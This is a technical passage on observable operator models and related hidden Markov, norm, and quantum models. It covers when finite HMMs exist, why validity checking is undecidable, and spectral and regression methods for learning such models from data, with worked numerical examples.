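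The process has a finite HMM exactly when $K$ can be chosen to be polyhedral. If $K$ is polyhedral, its edges can serve as hidden states. Take a minimal OOM and a vector $v_j$ along each edge, scaled so that its entries add up to one. Since $\tau_av_j$ is in $K$, it equals $\sum_i t_{ij}v_i$ for some non-negative weights $t_{ij}$. The weight $t_{ij}$ is the probability that the HMM, when in state $j$, emits $a$ and moves to state $i$. Over all symbols and all $i$, these weights add up to one, as transition probabilities must. Conversely, the beliefs of an HMM with $n$ states lie in the cone of non-negative vectors, which has $n$ edges. Converting to the coordinates of a minimal OOM may change the number of edges but keeps it finite.

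The interpretable OOM of the two-state process from earlier sections has negative entries, but it has a polyhedral cone whose edges run through $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac15,\tfrac45)$, the next-symbol probabilities from the two hidden states. The operator for $a$ takes the first vector to $(0.1375,0.3625)$, which is $\tfrac18$ of the first plus $\tfrac38$ of the second. These weights form the first column of the HMM's matrix for $a$.

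A closed cone of this sort in a plane has at most two edges and cannot be curved. Every valid two-dimensional OOM therefore has an equivalent HMM, and the smallest rank of a process without one is three.

The clock has no such polyhedral cone. The cone would have to contain $w_0$, which is off the first axis, and a rotation by 1 radian about that axis would have to map the cone into itself. Repeating this rotation comes as close as we like to a rotation by any angle, so every rotation about the axis would have to leave the cone unchanged. But a polyhedral cone has finitely many edges, so a small enough rotation moves any edge that is off the axis to a place where there was no edge. The cone could therefore have edges only along the axis, and then it could not contain $w_0$. The same argument works for any angle that is not a rational fraction of a full turn.

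Jaeger originally required $K$ to be *pointed*, meaning it never contains both a non-zero vector and its negative. He withdrew this requirement in 2017 after Mark Saaltink found a counterexample. In it, $\tau_a$ and $\tau_b$ are diagonal matrices with diagonals $(-1,-1,0)$ and $(2,2,1)$, and the starting state is $(-1,1,1)$. (The erratum prints the last entry as 0, but the entries would then not sum to one.) This OOM always emits $b$. Applying $\tau_a$ once gives $(1,-1,0)$ and applying it again gives $(-1,1,0)$, so the cone contains a vector and its negative. The correction matters only for OOMs that are not minimal. If $v$ and $-v$ are both in $K$, every test has a prediction of zero from $v$, and in a minimal OOM only the zero vector has that property. Adhikary, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) still state the criterion with a pointed cone in *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum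 Markov Models*.

### How large an HMM can have to be

If the angle is a rational fraction of a turn, a finite HMM exists, but it may be large. Suppose the angle is $7/44$ of a turn, which is 0.9996 radians. After 44 $a$'s the state points in its original direction again, so the HMM only has to count the $a$'s since the last $b$, starting over at 44. According to Jaeger, no smaller HMM can produce the process, because the number of states must be at least the smallest number of steps that makes a whole number of turns. The matrix for $a$ in an HMM has no negative entries, so it can sustain a rotation only by moving probability round a cycle of states, and a cycle of 44 steps needs 44 states.

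The rank stays at 3 for all these angles, so it gives no upper bound on the size of the smallest HMM. As we bring the angle closer to 1 radian, using fractions with ever larger denominators, the HMMs grow without bound. Any other sequence of HMMs that approaches the clock must also grow without bound, because a limit of HMMs with $n$ states is itself an HMM with at most $n$ states. Löhr, Szkoła and Ay (2018), in *Process Dimension of Classical and Non-Commutative Processes*, prove that a limit of processes that all have the same rank cannot have a higher rank.

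A rough approximation can use far fewer than 44 states. Jaeger estimates that a reasonable one needs at least six, since a full turn takes about six steps.

### Rank and non-negative rank

The *non-negative rank* of a matrix with no negative entries is the smallest $k$ for which the matrix is a product $BU$, where $B$ has $k$ columns, $U$ has $k$ rows and neither has a negative entry. Ordinary rank is defined the same way but allows negative entries, so it is never larger. For an HMM, the system-dynamics matrix factors as $D=BU$, where $B$ contains beliefs over hidden states and $U$ contains predictions from those states. Neither factor has a negative entry, so the HMM needs at least as many states as the non-negative rank of $D$, which is often a better lower bound than the rank.

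A process whose matrix has finite non-negative rank may still have no finite HMM, and the clock is an example. When the clock's states are scaled so that their first entry is 1, they lie on a circle of radius $0.333$ around the axis. Any vector scaled this way gives non-negative predictions for every test if it is within $0.4197$ of the axis. Further out, the formula gives some run of $a$'s followed by a $b$ a negative probability. A regular pentagon with its corners $0.4197$ from the axis encloses the circle of states, since its sides come no closer to the axis than $0.4197\cos36^\circ\approx0.340$. Every state is then a non-negative mixture of the five corners, and every corner gives non-negative predictions. The clock's matrix, which has rank 3, therefore has non-negative rank at most 5.

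The five corners reproduce the whole table of predictions, but they cannot serve as the states of an HMM. An $a$ turns the pentagon by 57.3 degrees, which moves its corners outside the original pentagon, since a pentagon coincides with itself only after turning by a multiple of 72 degrees. No transition probabilities between the corners can describe that turn. An HMM needs a factorisation with a cone that every update maps into itself, which is the third condition on the cone.

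### Why validity is hard to check

The cone criterion gives no method for finding a cone, and Jaeger's own example shows how easy it is to make a mistake. The original article described the cone for the clock as obviously suitable. More than a decade later, *An improved probability clock* (Jaeger, 2012) reported that Mingjie Zhao had found angles for which the starting vector $(0.75,0,0.25)$ leads to negative "probabilities".

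An angle of 2 radians does not give a valid process. The formula for $P(a^t)$ then has $\sin2t$ and $\cos2t$ in place of $\sin t$ and $\cos t$, which gives $P(aa)=0.0993$ and $P(aaa)=0.1150$. A run of three $a$s cannot be more probable than a run of two, and the probability of $aab$ would be $-0.0157$. For angles that are not rational fractions of a turn, the condition $P(a^{t+1})\le P(a^t)$ holds for every $t$ exactly when the cosine of the angle is at least $\tfrac18$. This allows turns of up to about 83 degrees in either direction, so the original clock, at 57 degrees, is valid. Jaeger's replacement vector, $(0.9,0,0.1)$, works for all angles because the oscillating part is smaller.

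The clock is easy to check because a $b$ always resets it. But in general, whether a model gives any sequence a negative probability is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for every model. A program that calculates the probabilities of more and more sequences will eventually find a negative one if it exists, but otherwise the program will never stop.

Denis and Esposito prove this in *Rational stochastic languages* for weighted automata that are meant to define a probability distribution over finite words. Such an automaton must give no word a negative value, and the values must add up to one. A program can check the sum in polynomial time, so the only difficulty is checking that no word has a negative value.

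Their proof uses a known undecidable problem about automata that accept each word $w$ with some probability $r(w)$. Given such an automaton and a threshold $\lambda$, no program can always decide whether some word has $r(w)<\lambda$. With an alphabet of $m$ symbols, let

$$f(w)=\frac{r(w)-\lambda}{(m+1)^{|w|+1}},$$

where $|w|$ is the length of $w$. There are $m^n$ words of length $n$, so the factors $1/(m+1)^{|w|+1}$ add up to one over all words. The sum of $f$ over all words is therefore a finite number that a program can calculate. If it is negative, some word must be below the threshold. If it is positive, divide $f$ by it. The result adds up to one, a weighted automaton can compute it, and it is a probability distribution exactly when no word is below the threshold. A program that could check validity would therefore solve the undecidable problem as well. (The case where the sum is zero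 needs a small adjustment.)

The result carries over to OOMs, because a distribution over words becomes an endless process if each word is followed by a special symbol that repeats forever. Adhikary and colleagues credit the result for OOMs to Eric Wiewiora (2007), whose dissertation, *Modeling probability distributions with predictive state representations*, settles several open problems in PSR theory. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) and *Stochastic Languages at Sub-stochastic Cost* (2025) study automata that read a word once while updating a few numerical registers. Here too, even if the updates are linear, which makes these machines equivalent to weighted automata, no program can always decide whether one of them defines a probability distribution.

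Matrices can be restricted to a special form that guarantees validity, as HMMs do by banning negative entries, but Denis and Esposito prove that any such restriction excludes some distributions. If a program can list the members of a family of weighted automata with rational weights, and all of them define probability distributions, then the family omits some distribution that a rational weighted automaton can define. They also listed as open whether a program can decide if a given weighted automaton has an equivalent one with non-negative weights, which would be an HMM for words.

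### Norm-OOMs

Negative values also turn up in models estimated from data, which Zhao and Jaeger say has kept OOMs from replacing HMMs in practice. Zhao and Jaeger (2007), in *Norm observable operator models*, proposed a model that cannot produce them. Like an OOM, a *norm-OOM* has a state vector and a matrix $\phi_a$ for each symbol, but the probability of a sequence is the squared length of the resulting vector:

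$$P(a_0a_1\cdots a_k)=\lVert\phi_{a_k}\cdots\phi_{a_1}\phi_{a_0}v_0\rVert^2.$$

A squared length is never negative. For the probabilities to add up to one, $v_0$ must have length 1 and the matrices must satisfy $\sum_a\phi_a^{\mathsf T}\phi_a=I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Then for any $v$,

$$\sum_a\lVert\phi_av\rVert^2=v^{\mathsf T}\Big(\sum_a\phi_a^{\mathsf T}\phi_a\Big)v=\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

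Both conditions are finite equations, so anyone can check them. Here is a norm-OOM with just two dimensions:

$$\phi_a=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.4&0.3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \phi_b=\sqrt3\begin{pmatrix}0.4&-0.3\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad v_0=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

After one $a$ the vector is $(0.6,-0.4)$, so $P(a)=0.36+0.16=0.52$. After two it is $(0.04,-0.36)$, so $P(aa)=0.1312$. The probability of another $a$ after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 $a$'s is 0.52, 0.25, 0.65, 0.84, 0.36 and 0.30. This is another probability clock that resets at every $b$. $P(a^t)$ is again $0.5^t$ times the sum of a constant and an oscillation, now with an angle of about 1.76 radians. The cosine of this angle is exactly $-0.19$, so the angle is not a rational fraction of a turn, and no finite HMM produces this process either.

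The squared length is not linear in $v$, but it is linear in the products $v_iv_j$ of the vector's entries, and these products also update linearly. *Norm Observable Operator Models* (Zhao and Jaeger, 2009) therefore treats the model as a variant of an OOM. Since $n$ entries have $n^2$ products, every $n$-dimensional norm-OOM is an OOM with $n^2$ dimensions. In the example, $v_1v_2$ and $v_2v_1$ are equal, so three dimensions are enough.

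Norm-OOMs can therefore produce some processes that finite HMMs cannot. Adhikary and colleagues note that a norm-OOM can represent any process if it may have infinitely many dimensions, but that nobody knew whether finite-dimensional norm-OOMs can represent every finite HMM.

### Hidden quantum Markov models

*Hidden quantum Markov models* close that gap. They replace the vector with an $n\times n$ matrix $\rho$ of complex numbers that physicists call a *density matrix*. Its diagonal entries add up to one, and it is *positive semidefinite*, which means that $v^\dagger\rho v\ge0$ for every vector $v$. The dagger means swapping rows and columns and taking complex conjugates. When the model emits symbol $a$, the matrix changes to

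$$\rho\;\to\;\sum_wK_{a,w}\,\rho\,K_{a,w}^\dagger,$$

and the sum of the new diagonal entries is the probability of $a$. Dividing by it gives the next state. Each symbol may have several matrices $K_{a,w}$, and the products $K_{a,w}^\dagger K_{a,w}$ over all symbols and all $w$ must add up to the identity. The update keeps $\rho$ positive semidefinite, so no probability can be negative.

A norm-OOM is the special case with real numbers, one matrix per symbol and $\rho=vv^{\mathsf T}$. An HMM is another special case, with its beliefs on the diagonal of $\rho$ and zeros elsewhere. Each possible move from state $j$ to state $i$ with symbol $a$ has a matrix $K$ whose only non-zero entry, in row $i$ and column $j$, is the square root of that move's probability. The update then moves the probabilities along the diagonal exactly as the HMM does and keeps the other entries at zero. Non-zero entries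 off the diagonal let the quantum model produce processes like the clock. An ordinary computer can do the matrix arithmetic.

Adhikary and colleagues also trained these models, and found that a quantum model with $5\times5$ matrices and three matrices per symbol was enough to model data from an HMM with six hidden states. The quantum models were also more accurate than HMMs with the same $n$ at recognising boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of DNA. However, the number of parameters grows much faster with $n$ in the quantum model, so this comparison does not show that quantum models are more accurate than HMMs with the same number of parameters.

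Every hidden quantum Markov model with an $n\times n$ density matrix is equivalent to an OOM of dimension at most $n^2$. Adhikary and colleagues left open whether every process of finite rank has a finite quantum model. The known processes without a finite HMM could not settle this question. In the oldest family, due to Fox and Rubin and to Dharmadhikari and Nadkarni, each $a$ is followed by a run of exactly $\ell$ $b$'s with probability $\lambda^\ell\sin^2(\ell\alpha/2)$, where $\lambda$ is at most one half. If $\alpha/\pi$ is irrational, no finite HMM produces the process, but *Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process with finite memory* (Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter, 2022) gives a quantum model for it with a $3\times3$ density matrix.

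They then answered the open question in the negative, again with cones. A process with a finite quantum model must have a cone that is a slice of the cone of positive semidefinite matrices, or a linear image of such a slice. Finitely many polynomial inequalities can describe any such cone. The clock's cone is circular and meets this condition, since the inequalities $y^2+z^2\le r^2x^2$ and $x\ge0$ describe it.

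To find a process that fails the test, Fanizza and colleagues built three-dimensional operators around the *exponential cone*. At $x_2=1$ this cone consists of the points with $x_1\ge e^{x_3}$, so its boundary is the graph of the exponential function, which no polynomial equation can describe. One operator multiplies $x_1$ by a number $a>1$ and adds $\ln a$ to $x_3$, which moves points along the curve. Another does the same with a number $b<1$, which moves them in the opposite direction. If $\ln a/\ln b$ is irrational, combinations of the two can move a point on the curve arbitrarily close to any other. A third operator resets the vector to a fixed starting point. With suitably chosen parameters, the exponential cone is the only closed cone that meets the conditions, so no finite quantum model can produce the process. Fanizza and colleagues also found examples with four symbols, using cones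 bounded by irrational powers.

Finite HMMs produce only some of the processes that finite quantum models produce, and finite quantum models produce only some of the processes of finite rank. Linear algebra is enough to find a process's smallest general finite-rank model from its sequence probabilities, but nobody has a comparably simple procedure for finding its smallest HMM or quantum model.

These separations concern exact models, and noise can weaken them. Fanizza and colleagues added a small amount of memory-erasing noise to a quantum model with a $2\times2$ density matrix. The argument that rules out HMMs no longer applies to the noisy processes, but for the least favourable angle, the number of hidden states an exact HMM needs grows at least in proportion to $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the strength of the noise. A hundredfold reduction in noise therefore raises this lower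 bound tenfold. The paper leaves open how many states an HMM needs if it only has to approximate the process.

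## Learning the model from data

The probabilities of short sequences fully determine a finite-rank process, and we can estimate them by counting how often each sequence occurs in the data. Jaeger used this to build a learning algorithm that does not require guessing hidden states and needs only one pass through the data. The algorithm's difficulties all come from errors in the counts.

### Counting short sequences

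The algorithm estimates an interpretable OOM with characteristic events $A_1,\dots,A_m$, in which the vector $\tau_hw_0$ lists the probabilities of the history $h$ followed by each event. The operator for a symbol $a$ must turn this list into the list for $ha$:

$$\tau_a\begin{pmatrix}P(hA_1)\\\vdots\\P(hA_m)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}P(haA_1)\\\vdots\\P(haA_m)\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we know what a linear map does to $m$ independent vectors, we know the whole map. We therefore need only $m$ histories, or $m$ sets of histories, which Jaeger calls *indicative events* $B_1,\dots,B_m$. Once someone has chosen $m$ and the events, there are three steps:

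1. Leave out the last symbol of the data, count how often $A_i$ follows $B_j$, and write the count in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix $V$.
2. For each symbol $a$, count in the full data how often $B_j$, $a$ and $A_i$ occur in a row, and write the count in the same place in a matrix $W_a$.
3. Compute $\tau_a=W_aV^{-1}$.

Raw counts can be used in place of probabilities because the totals cancel in the third step. Leaving out the last symbol makes both counts cover the same occurrences of $B_j$, so the columns of $\sum_a\tau_a$ sum to one, as the definition of an OOM requires. For a stationary process, the starting vector contains the relative frequencies of the characteristic events. Counting takes time proportional to the length of the data, and the matrix arithmetic takes time proportional to the number of symbols times $m^3$.

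Jaeger runs the algorithm on the sequence $abbbaaaabaabbbabbbbb$, with the single symbols $a$ and $b$ as both the characteristic and the indicative events.

The counts are

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\4&7\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_a=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_b=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

For example, the 1 in $W_a$ counts the single occurrence of $bab$. Multiplying by $V^{-1}$ gives

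$$\tau_a=\begin{pmatrix}3/8&1/8\\5/8&-1/8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tau_b=\begin{pmatrix}-1/16&5/16\\1/16&11/16\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_0=\begin{pmatrix}8/20\\12/20\end{pmatrix}.$$

The starting vector follows from the 8 $a$'s and 12 $b$'s in the sequence. (The article's final model prints it as $(9/20,11/20)$, but only the counted vector reproduces the article's later calculation.)

The entries of the state should be the probabilities that the next symbol is $a$ or $b$. If we feed the model alternating symbols, they become:

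| history | next symbol is $a$ | next symbol is $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| $a$ | 0.563 | 0.438 |
| $ab$ | 0.232 | 0.768 |
| $aba$ | 0.788 | 0.212 |
| $abab$ | 0.080 | 0.920 |
| $ababa$ | 1.821 | −0.821 |

The model therefore gives the sequence $ababab$ a "probability" of −0.00056, or −0.00052 if it starts from the printed starting vector. The negative value comes from the $-1/8$ in $\tau_a$. From a state $(x,y)$, the model computes the probability of $a$ followed by $b$ as $\tfrac58x-\tfrac18y$, which is negative whenever $y$ is more than five times $x$, and after $abab$, $y$ is more than eleven times $x$.

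Jaeger wanted a procedure that converts an invalid estimate into the nearest valid OOM, but saw no way to build one without a test for validity. Checking validity was later proved undecidable. Invalid estimates can still be useful for sequences that are short and not too improbable. Programs that use them usually replace negative values with zero or a small positive number.

With more data, the algorithm can be very accurate. Jaeger generated 30,000 symbols from the probability clock and estimated a three-dimensional OOM from them. The average error in the operators' entries was 0.0038, or 1.7 per cent of the average entry. The predictions were still close to the true ones after 30 $a$'s in a row. Such a run has a probability of about $5\times10^{-10}$, so it almost certainly never occurred in the data. The model can predict what follows it because the rank is 3, so the probabilities of short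 runs determine those of long ones.

### Spectral learning

The accuracy of the counting algorithm depends considerably on the choice of events. Jaeger offers rules of thumb, such as grouping sequences whose probabilities rise and fall together across the indicative events. *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) presents a method that avoids the choice. It counts all single symbols, pairs and triples, then uses linear algebra to find the $m$ combinations that matter.

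Suppose an HMM has $m$ hidden states and $n\ge m$ symbols. The method estimates three kinds of table from the first three symbols of many independent sequences:

- $P_1$ lists the probability of each symbol in first place.
- $P_{2,1}$ contains the probabilities of all pairs, with a row for each second symbol and a column for each first symbol.
- $P_{3,x,1}$, of which there is one for each symbol $x$, contains the probabilities of all triples with $x$ in the middle. Its rows stand for the third symbol and its columns for the first.

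Let $O$ be the table of emission probabilities, with a column for each state, let $T$ contain the transition probabilities from column to row, and let $\pi$ be the starting distribution. The pair table factors as

$$P_{2,1}=O\,T\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,O^{\mathsf T},$$

so its rank is at most $m$, however many symbols there are.

The next step is a *singular value decomposition* of $P_{2,1}$. This writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each with a non-negative weight called a *singular value*. Keeping the $m$ terms with the largest weights gives the closest matrix of rank $m$. The terms also supply an $n\times m$ matrix $U$, whose columns are the $m$ directions in which the probabilities of the next symbol vary most. The operator for symbol $x$ is then

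$$B_x=(U^{\mathsf T}P_{3,x,1})(U^{\mathsf T}P_{2,1})^+,$$

where $^+$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square.

To see why this works, let $A_x$ be the HMM's own operator for $x$. The triple table factors as $P_{3,x,1}=O A_x T\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)O^{\mathsf T}$. Everything after $A_x$ also appears in $P_{2,1}$, and the pseudo-inverse cancels it, which leaves

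$$B_x=(U^{\mathsf T}O)\,A_x\,(U^{\mathsf T}O)^{-1}.$$

This is the HMM's operator after a change of basis, so the two models describe the same process. The starting vector is $U^{\mathsf T}P_1$, and the row $P_1^{\mathsf T}(U^{\mathsf T}P_{2,1})^+$ replaces the row of ones. Multiplying the state by $U$ gives the probabilities of all $n$ next symbols.

If the number of symbols equals the number of states, $U$ can be the identity matrix. The formula then becomes $B_x=P_{3,x,1}P_{2,1}^{-1}$, which is the counting algorithm with single symbols as events. Spectral learning generalises that algorithm to tables with many more rows and columns than the model has dimensions.

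### Rank conditions and the smallest singular value

The method requires every state to have a positive starting probability and both $O$ and $T$ to have rank $m$. The matrix $O$ has rank below $m$ if one state's emission probabilities are a mixture of those of other states, and a learner could then confuse that state with the mixture. Longer windows of observations help if the states give different probabilities to later observations. The source that tosses a coin ten times and then repeats the results needs much longer windows, because its first pairs and triples have exactly the same distribution as those of a fair coin.

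Some such condition is necessary, because learning arbitrary HMMs is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. The condition on $T$ is stricter than it needs to be. Hsu and colleagues report that Siddiqi, Boots and Gordon later extended the method to HMMs with more than $m$ states whose transition matrix has rank $m$.

With a finite sample, it also matters how close the matrices come to having a lower rank. Let $\sigma(M)$ be the $m$-th largest singular value of a matrix $M$, which is zero if the rank is below $m$. Hsu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the errors in the probabilities of all sequences of length $t$ add up to at most $\epsilon$ if the number of sampled triples is at least

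$$C\,\frac{t^2}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{m}{\sigma(O)^2\,\sigma(P_{2,1})^4}+\frac{m\,n_0}{\sigma(O)^2\,\sigma(P_{2,1})^2}\right)\log\frac1\eta.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $n_0$ is the number of symbols that account for nearly all the probability. Rare words in a large vocabulary therefore add little to the requirement.

The smallest singular value matters because the pseudo-inverse divides by it, which magnifies the sampling error in that direction. Halving $\sigma(P_{2,1})$ multiplies the first term by 16. In the two-state process from earlier sections, the pair table is

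$$P_{2,1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.125&0.225\\0.275&0.375\end{pmatrix},$$

and its singular values are 0.531 and 0.028. The first term in the brackets is then about 38 million, even for two states and two symbols. The proof also assumes that the sampling error in $P_{2,1}$ is at most a third of 0.028, and the paper's bound on that error guarantees this with 95 per cent confidence only from about 103,000 triples. These are worst-case guarantees. They describe how the difficulty grows better than they predict how much data a particular problem needs.

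The factor $t^2$ arises because errors build up over a long sequence. Hsu and colleagues also prove a bound for predicting the next symbol from the history. This bound does not grow with $t$, because each new observation corrects the state. It requires that every state can emit every symbol and then move to any state. The two-state process fails this condition because its second state never moves to itself.

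Foster and colleagues reduce the number of parameters by also projecting the middle symbol of each triple onto the $m$ directions. With 10,000 words and 50 dimensions, this replaces the 25 million numbers in the separate operators with a table of $50^3=125{,}000$, from which they compute the operator for any word. The accuracy guarantee then does not depend on vocabulary size, although it assumes that $U$ is already correct. It limits the relative error of each probability, which is more useful for improbable sequences because even a small absolute error can exceed their probability. Its conditions can also be stated in terms of the estimated tables, so a user can check them.

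### Comparison with expectation-maximisation

The usual way to fit an HMM is *expectation-maximisation* (EM), called Baum–Welch when applied to HMMs. EM starts with guessed parameters, uses them to compute the probability of each hidden state at each step, and re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities. It repeats these steps until the probability of the data stops increasing. The result depends on the initial guess, because EM may stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit but a very different model would.

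Spectral learning needs no initial guess and has no local optima. If the process meets the rank conditions, the estimate converges to the correct model as the data grow. *A Consistent Method for Learning OOMs from Asymptotically Stationary Time Series Data* (Liu, 2018) gives two main arguments for preferring spectral learning to EM: this consistency, and the little computation that a method without iterations needs.

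A consistent estimator can still be inaccurate on a small sample. EM uses the probability of the entire sequence and always returns a valid HMM, whereas the basic spectral method uses only the frequencies of short windows and then inverts a noisy matrix. The spectral method therefore tends to do worse when data are scarce or the smallest singular value is close to the sampling error. With abundant data and a well-conditioned pair table, it has the advantage, because it is faster and cannot get stuck in local optima.

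Starting EM from a spectral estimate is difficult because EM needs initial transition and emission probabilities, and Hsu and colleagues consider recovering these from the operators generally unstable. For OOMs, Wu and Noé (2016), in *Spectral Learning of Dynamic Systems from Nonequilibrium Data*, found no effective method that maximises the probability of the data. They also regard negative probabilities as the main disadvantage of spectral learning, because filtering a signal with Bayes' rule requires proper probabilities. Anyszka points to *efficiency sharpening*, an algorithm that Jaeger and colleagues published in 2007, with which OOMs outperformed HMMs on a variety of datasets.

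### Short runs and missing values

The guarantees above assume that all sampled triples come from the same distribution. Protein simulations often violate this assumption because folding takes microseconds to milliseconds, while a single simulation may cover only nanoseconds, so each run mostly reflects its starting point. Wu and Noé prove that the spectral method still estimates the operators correctly, because changing the starting distribution changes the same factor in the pair and triple tables, and the pseudo-inverse cancels it.

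Wu and Noé recover the long-run behaviour of a system from runs that are each too short to reach it. Only the starting vector learned from such runs is wrong for the long-run process, so they replace it with the vector that the sum of the operators changes least.

A similar approach handles missing values, such as those left when patients in a medical study skip a visit. Discarding every window with a gap would waste data. Following a method by Michael Thon, Liu instead treats "recorded" and "missing" as if they were two actions, learns an input-output OOM from the pairs of action and observation, and keeps the part that describes the recorded process. The method assumes that whether a value is missing can depend on earlier recorded values, but not on the missing value itself or on later ones.

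### Systems with actions

A PSR learner has to find core tests (the *discovery problem*) and then estimate the weights for updating their predictions. Core tests correspond to linearly independent columns of the system-dynamics matrix. But sampling noise makes almost any set of estimated columns independent, so the learner must judge whether the independence is real. Earlier methods searched through sets of tests and performed a singular value decomposition for each set.

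Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon (2009), in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations*, avoid most of this search with a *transformed PSR*, a type of model that Rosencrantz and colleagues had introduced earlier. Its state consists of a few weighted sums of test predictions. The learner picks a set of tests and a set of groups of histories, both much larger than the expected dimension. It then estimates a table $J$ of the joint probabilities of histories and tests, with a row for each test, and a similar table $J_{ao}$ for each action-observation pair that occurs between them. With $U$ from the singular value decomposition of $J$, the operators are

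$$B_{ao}=(U^{\mathsf T}J_{ao})(U^{\mathsf T}J)^+.$$

The formula is the same as for HMMs, but with tests in place of next symbols and groups of histories in place of first symbols. It gives the operators of an ordinary linear PSR after a change of basis. The entries of the state are no longer probabilities, so they may be negative or greater than one.

The tables must contain the probability of each observation sequence if the agent takes certain actions, so the learner needs to control the actions during data collection. Ideally, it resets the system, follows a fixed exploration policy for a few steps and then carries out a test. If it can't reset the system, it can cut one long run into pieces and treat each as if it followed a reset. This *suffix-history* method is only approximately correct, because actions in one piece influence the histories of later pieces. An agent that chooses its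 data while it learns faces further exploration problems.

Boots and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a square arena, 45 units wide, with coloured walls and an obstacle in the middle. Each of the robot's six actions combined moving forward or staying in place with turning 15 degrees left, 15 degrees right or not at all, and its movements had small random errors. Its only input was a $16\times16$ colour image, or 768 numbers. Its position and direction were continuous, so a POMDP with one hidden state for each combination of the two would need infinitely many states.

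The training data were 10,000 runs of seven random actions each. Since no image was likely to occur twice, the learner described the past by its similarity to 2,000 sample sequences of three images, and the future by its similarity to another 2,000. It described the image between them by its similarity to 500 sample images. It took the samples from 2,000 runs and estimated the tables from the other 8,000. The table of past and future features had four million entries, far more than the number of runs, so the learner had to keep only the largest singular values to avoid fitting noise.

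The method produced a compact state without any built-in knowledge of the arena. Boots and colleagues then planned in the learned model, and the resulting policy was close to optimal in the original simulation.

### Learning by regression

In *Supervised Learning for Dynamical System Learning* (2015), Hefny, Downey and Gordon showed that several of these algorithms are special cases of ordinary regression. If the state is a list of predictions, the expected features of a longer stretch of the future are a linear function of the state, and the learner needs to find the weights of that function.

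The obvious approach is to regress what happened over the longer stretch on what happened over the shorter one. This gives wrong weights, because the two stretches overlap and share their random variation. For the two-state process, the correct prediction of two $a$'s in a row is

$$p(aa\mid h)=0.2\,p(a\mid h)+0.075\,p(b\mid h).$$

A direct regression on the observed next symbol gives a weight of 0.3125 to $a$ and zero to $b$, because $aa$ never occurs when the next symbol is $b$. These are the weights of a first-order Markov model, in which the probability of two more $a$s after a first $a$ is 0.098. The true value is 0.114.

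Two-stage regression avoids the problem by replacing observed outcomes with predictions from the past:

1. Regress the features of the shorter stretch on features of the history, and do the same for the longer stretch.
2. Regress the predictions for the longer stretch on those for the shorter one.

In the example, let the history be the first symbol. After an $a$, the first stage predicts probabilities of 0.3125 for $a$, 0.6875 for $b$ and 0.1141 for $aa$. After a $b$, it predicts 0.375, 0.625 and 0.1219. The only weights on the predictions for $a$ and $b$ that give the prediction for $aa$ in both cases are 0.2 and 0.075. Statisticians call this method *instrumental regression*. The history works as the instrument because it is related to the state but not to the random variation in what happens next.

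With symbol counts as features, the procedure reduces to the counting algorithm. The procedure's advantage is that its first stage can use any regression method, including non-linear methods and those that penalise large weights to limit noise. *An Efficient, Expressive and Local Minima-free Method for Learning Controlled Dynamical Systems* (2017) extends the procedure to systems with actions. In this extension, the state is a matrix that maps features of the planned actions to expected features of the observations, and the second stage finds the linear map from this matrix to its extended version. The learned models can also provide the starting weights for recurrent neural networks.

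### Choosing the dimension

All these methods need a dimension $m$. Jaeger thinks real systems very probably have an extremely high or infinite dimension, so looking for the true value makes little sense. The practical aim is to include as many dimensions as one can distinguish from noise with the data.

The two-state process shows how much data it can take to detect a single extra dimension. Its rank is 2 because the determinant of its pair table is $-0.015$ rather than zero. The standard error of this determinant, estimated from $N$ independent pairs, is about $0.231/\sqrt N$, so the true value is two standard errors from zero only when $N$ reaches about 950. With much less data, there is little evidence for preferring a two-dimensional model to a biased coin.

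The 20-symbol sequence fails the same test. The determinant of its $V$, after dividing the counts by their total of 18, is 0.049, with a standard error of about 0.056 if we treat the pairs as independent. The data do not support a second dimension, and including one led to the negative probabilities. A one-dimensional model would have given each symbol an independent 0.4 chance of being $a$, and its probabilities are always valid.

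For larger tables, the singular values take the place of the determinant. Jaeger recommends keeping $m$ small enough that $V$ still has full rank after allowing for noise. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) sets a minimum ratio of the smallest retained singular value to the largest, and reports that this is enough to estimate the rank of the Hankel matrix. In the two-state process, this ratio is 0.053, so a threshold of 0.1 would discard a real dimension even with unlimited data. Hsu and colleagues suggest cross-validation, which fits models with different values of $m$ and compares their predictions on held-out data.

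A model with too few dimensions can still be useful. Hsu and colleagues prove that if the true process is close to an $m$-state HMM, the total error is at most the distance to that HMM plus the usual estimation error. The distance must be small compared with the HMM's smallest singular value, or the method may pick the wrong directions.

This result assumes that a good finite model exists. Markov models with longer and longer windows, each of finite rank, can always approximate a process of infinite rank, but they may be far larger than necessary. Approximating the observable operators directly is difficult because, as Anyszka found, the space of futures lacks some of the limits that the standard theorems need.

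To fix this, Anyszka proposes adding the missing limits, which gives a Hilbert space, and then extending the operators to it. The thesis leaves the extension open, but it does prove that, under a mild condition, the operators never make a vector longer. By a standard theorem, any such linear map extends to the limits. Projecting the extended operators onto more and more dimensions then gives finite-dimensional models whose values for any fixed sequence converge to the true probabilities. This argument does not establish how many dimensions a given accuracy requires, and the projected models may still assign negative probabilities.

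## Planning and reinforcement learning with predictive states

An agent can plan with the prediction vector of a linear PSR much as it would with a belief state. However, a PSR that predicts every observation may still lack the information that determines the reward. An agent without exploratory data has to find a good policy by trial and error, which can take exponentially many trials even in a system of very low rank.

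### Values are linear in the prediction vector

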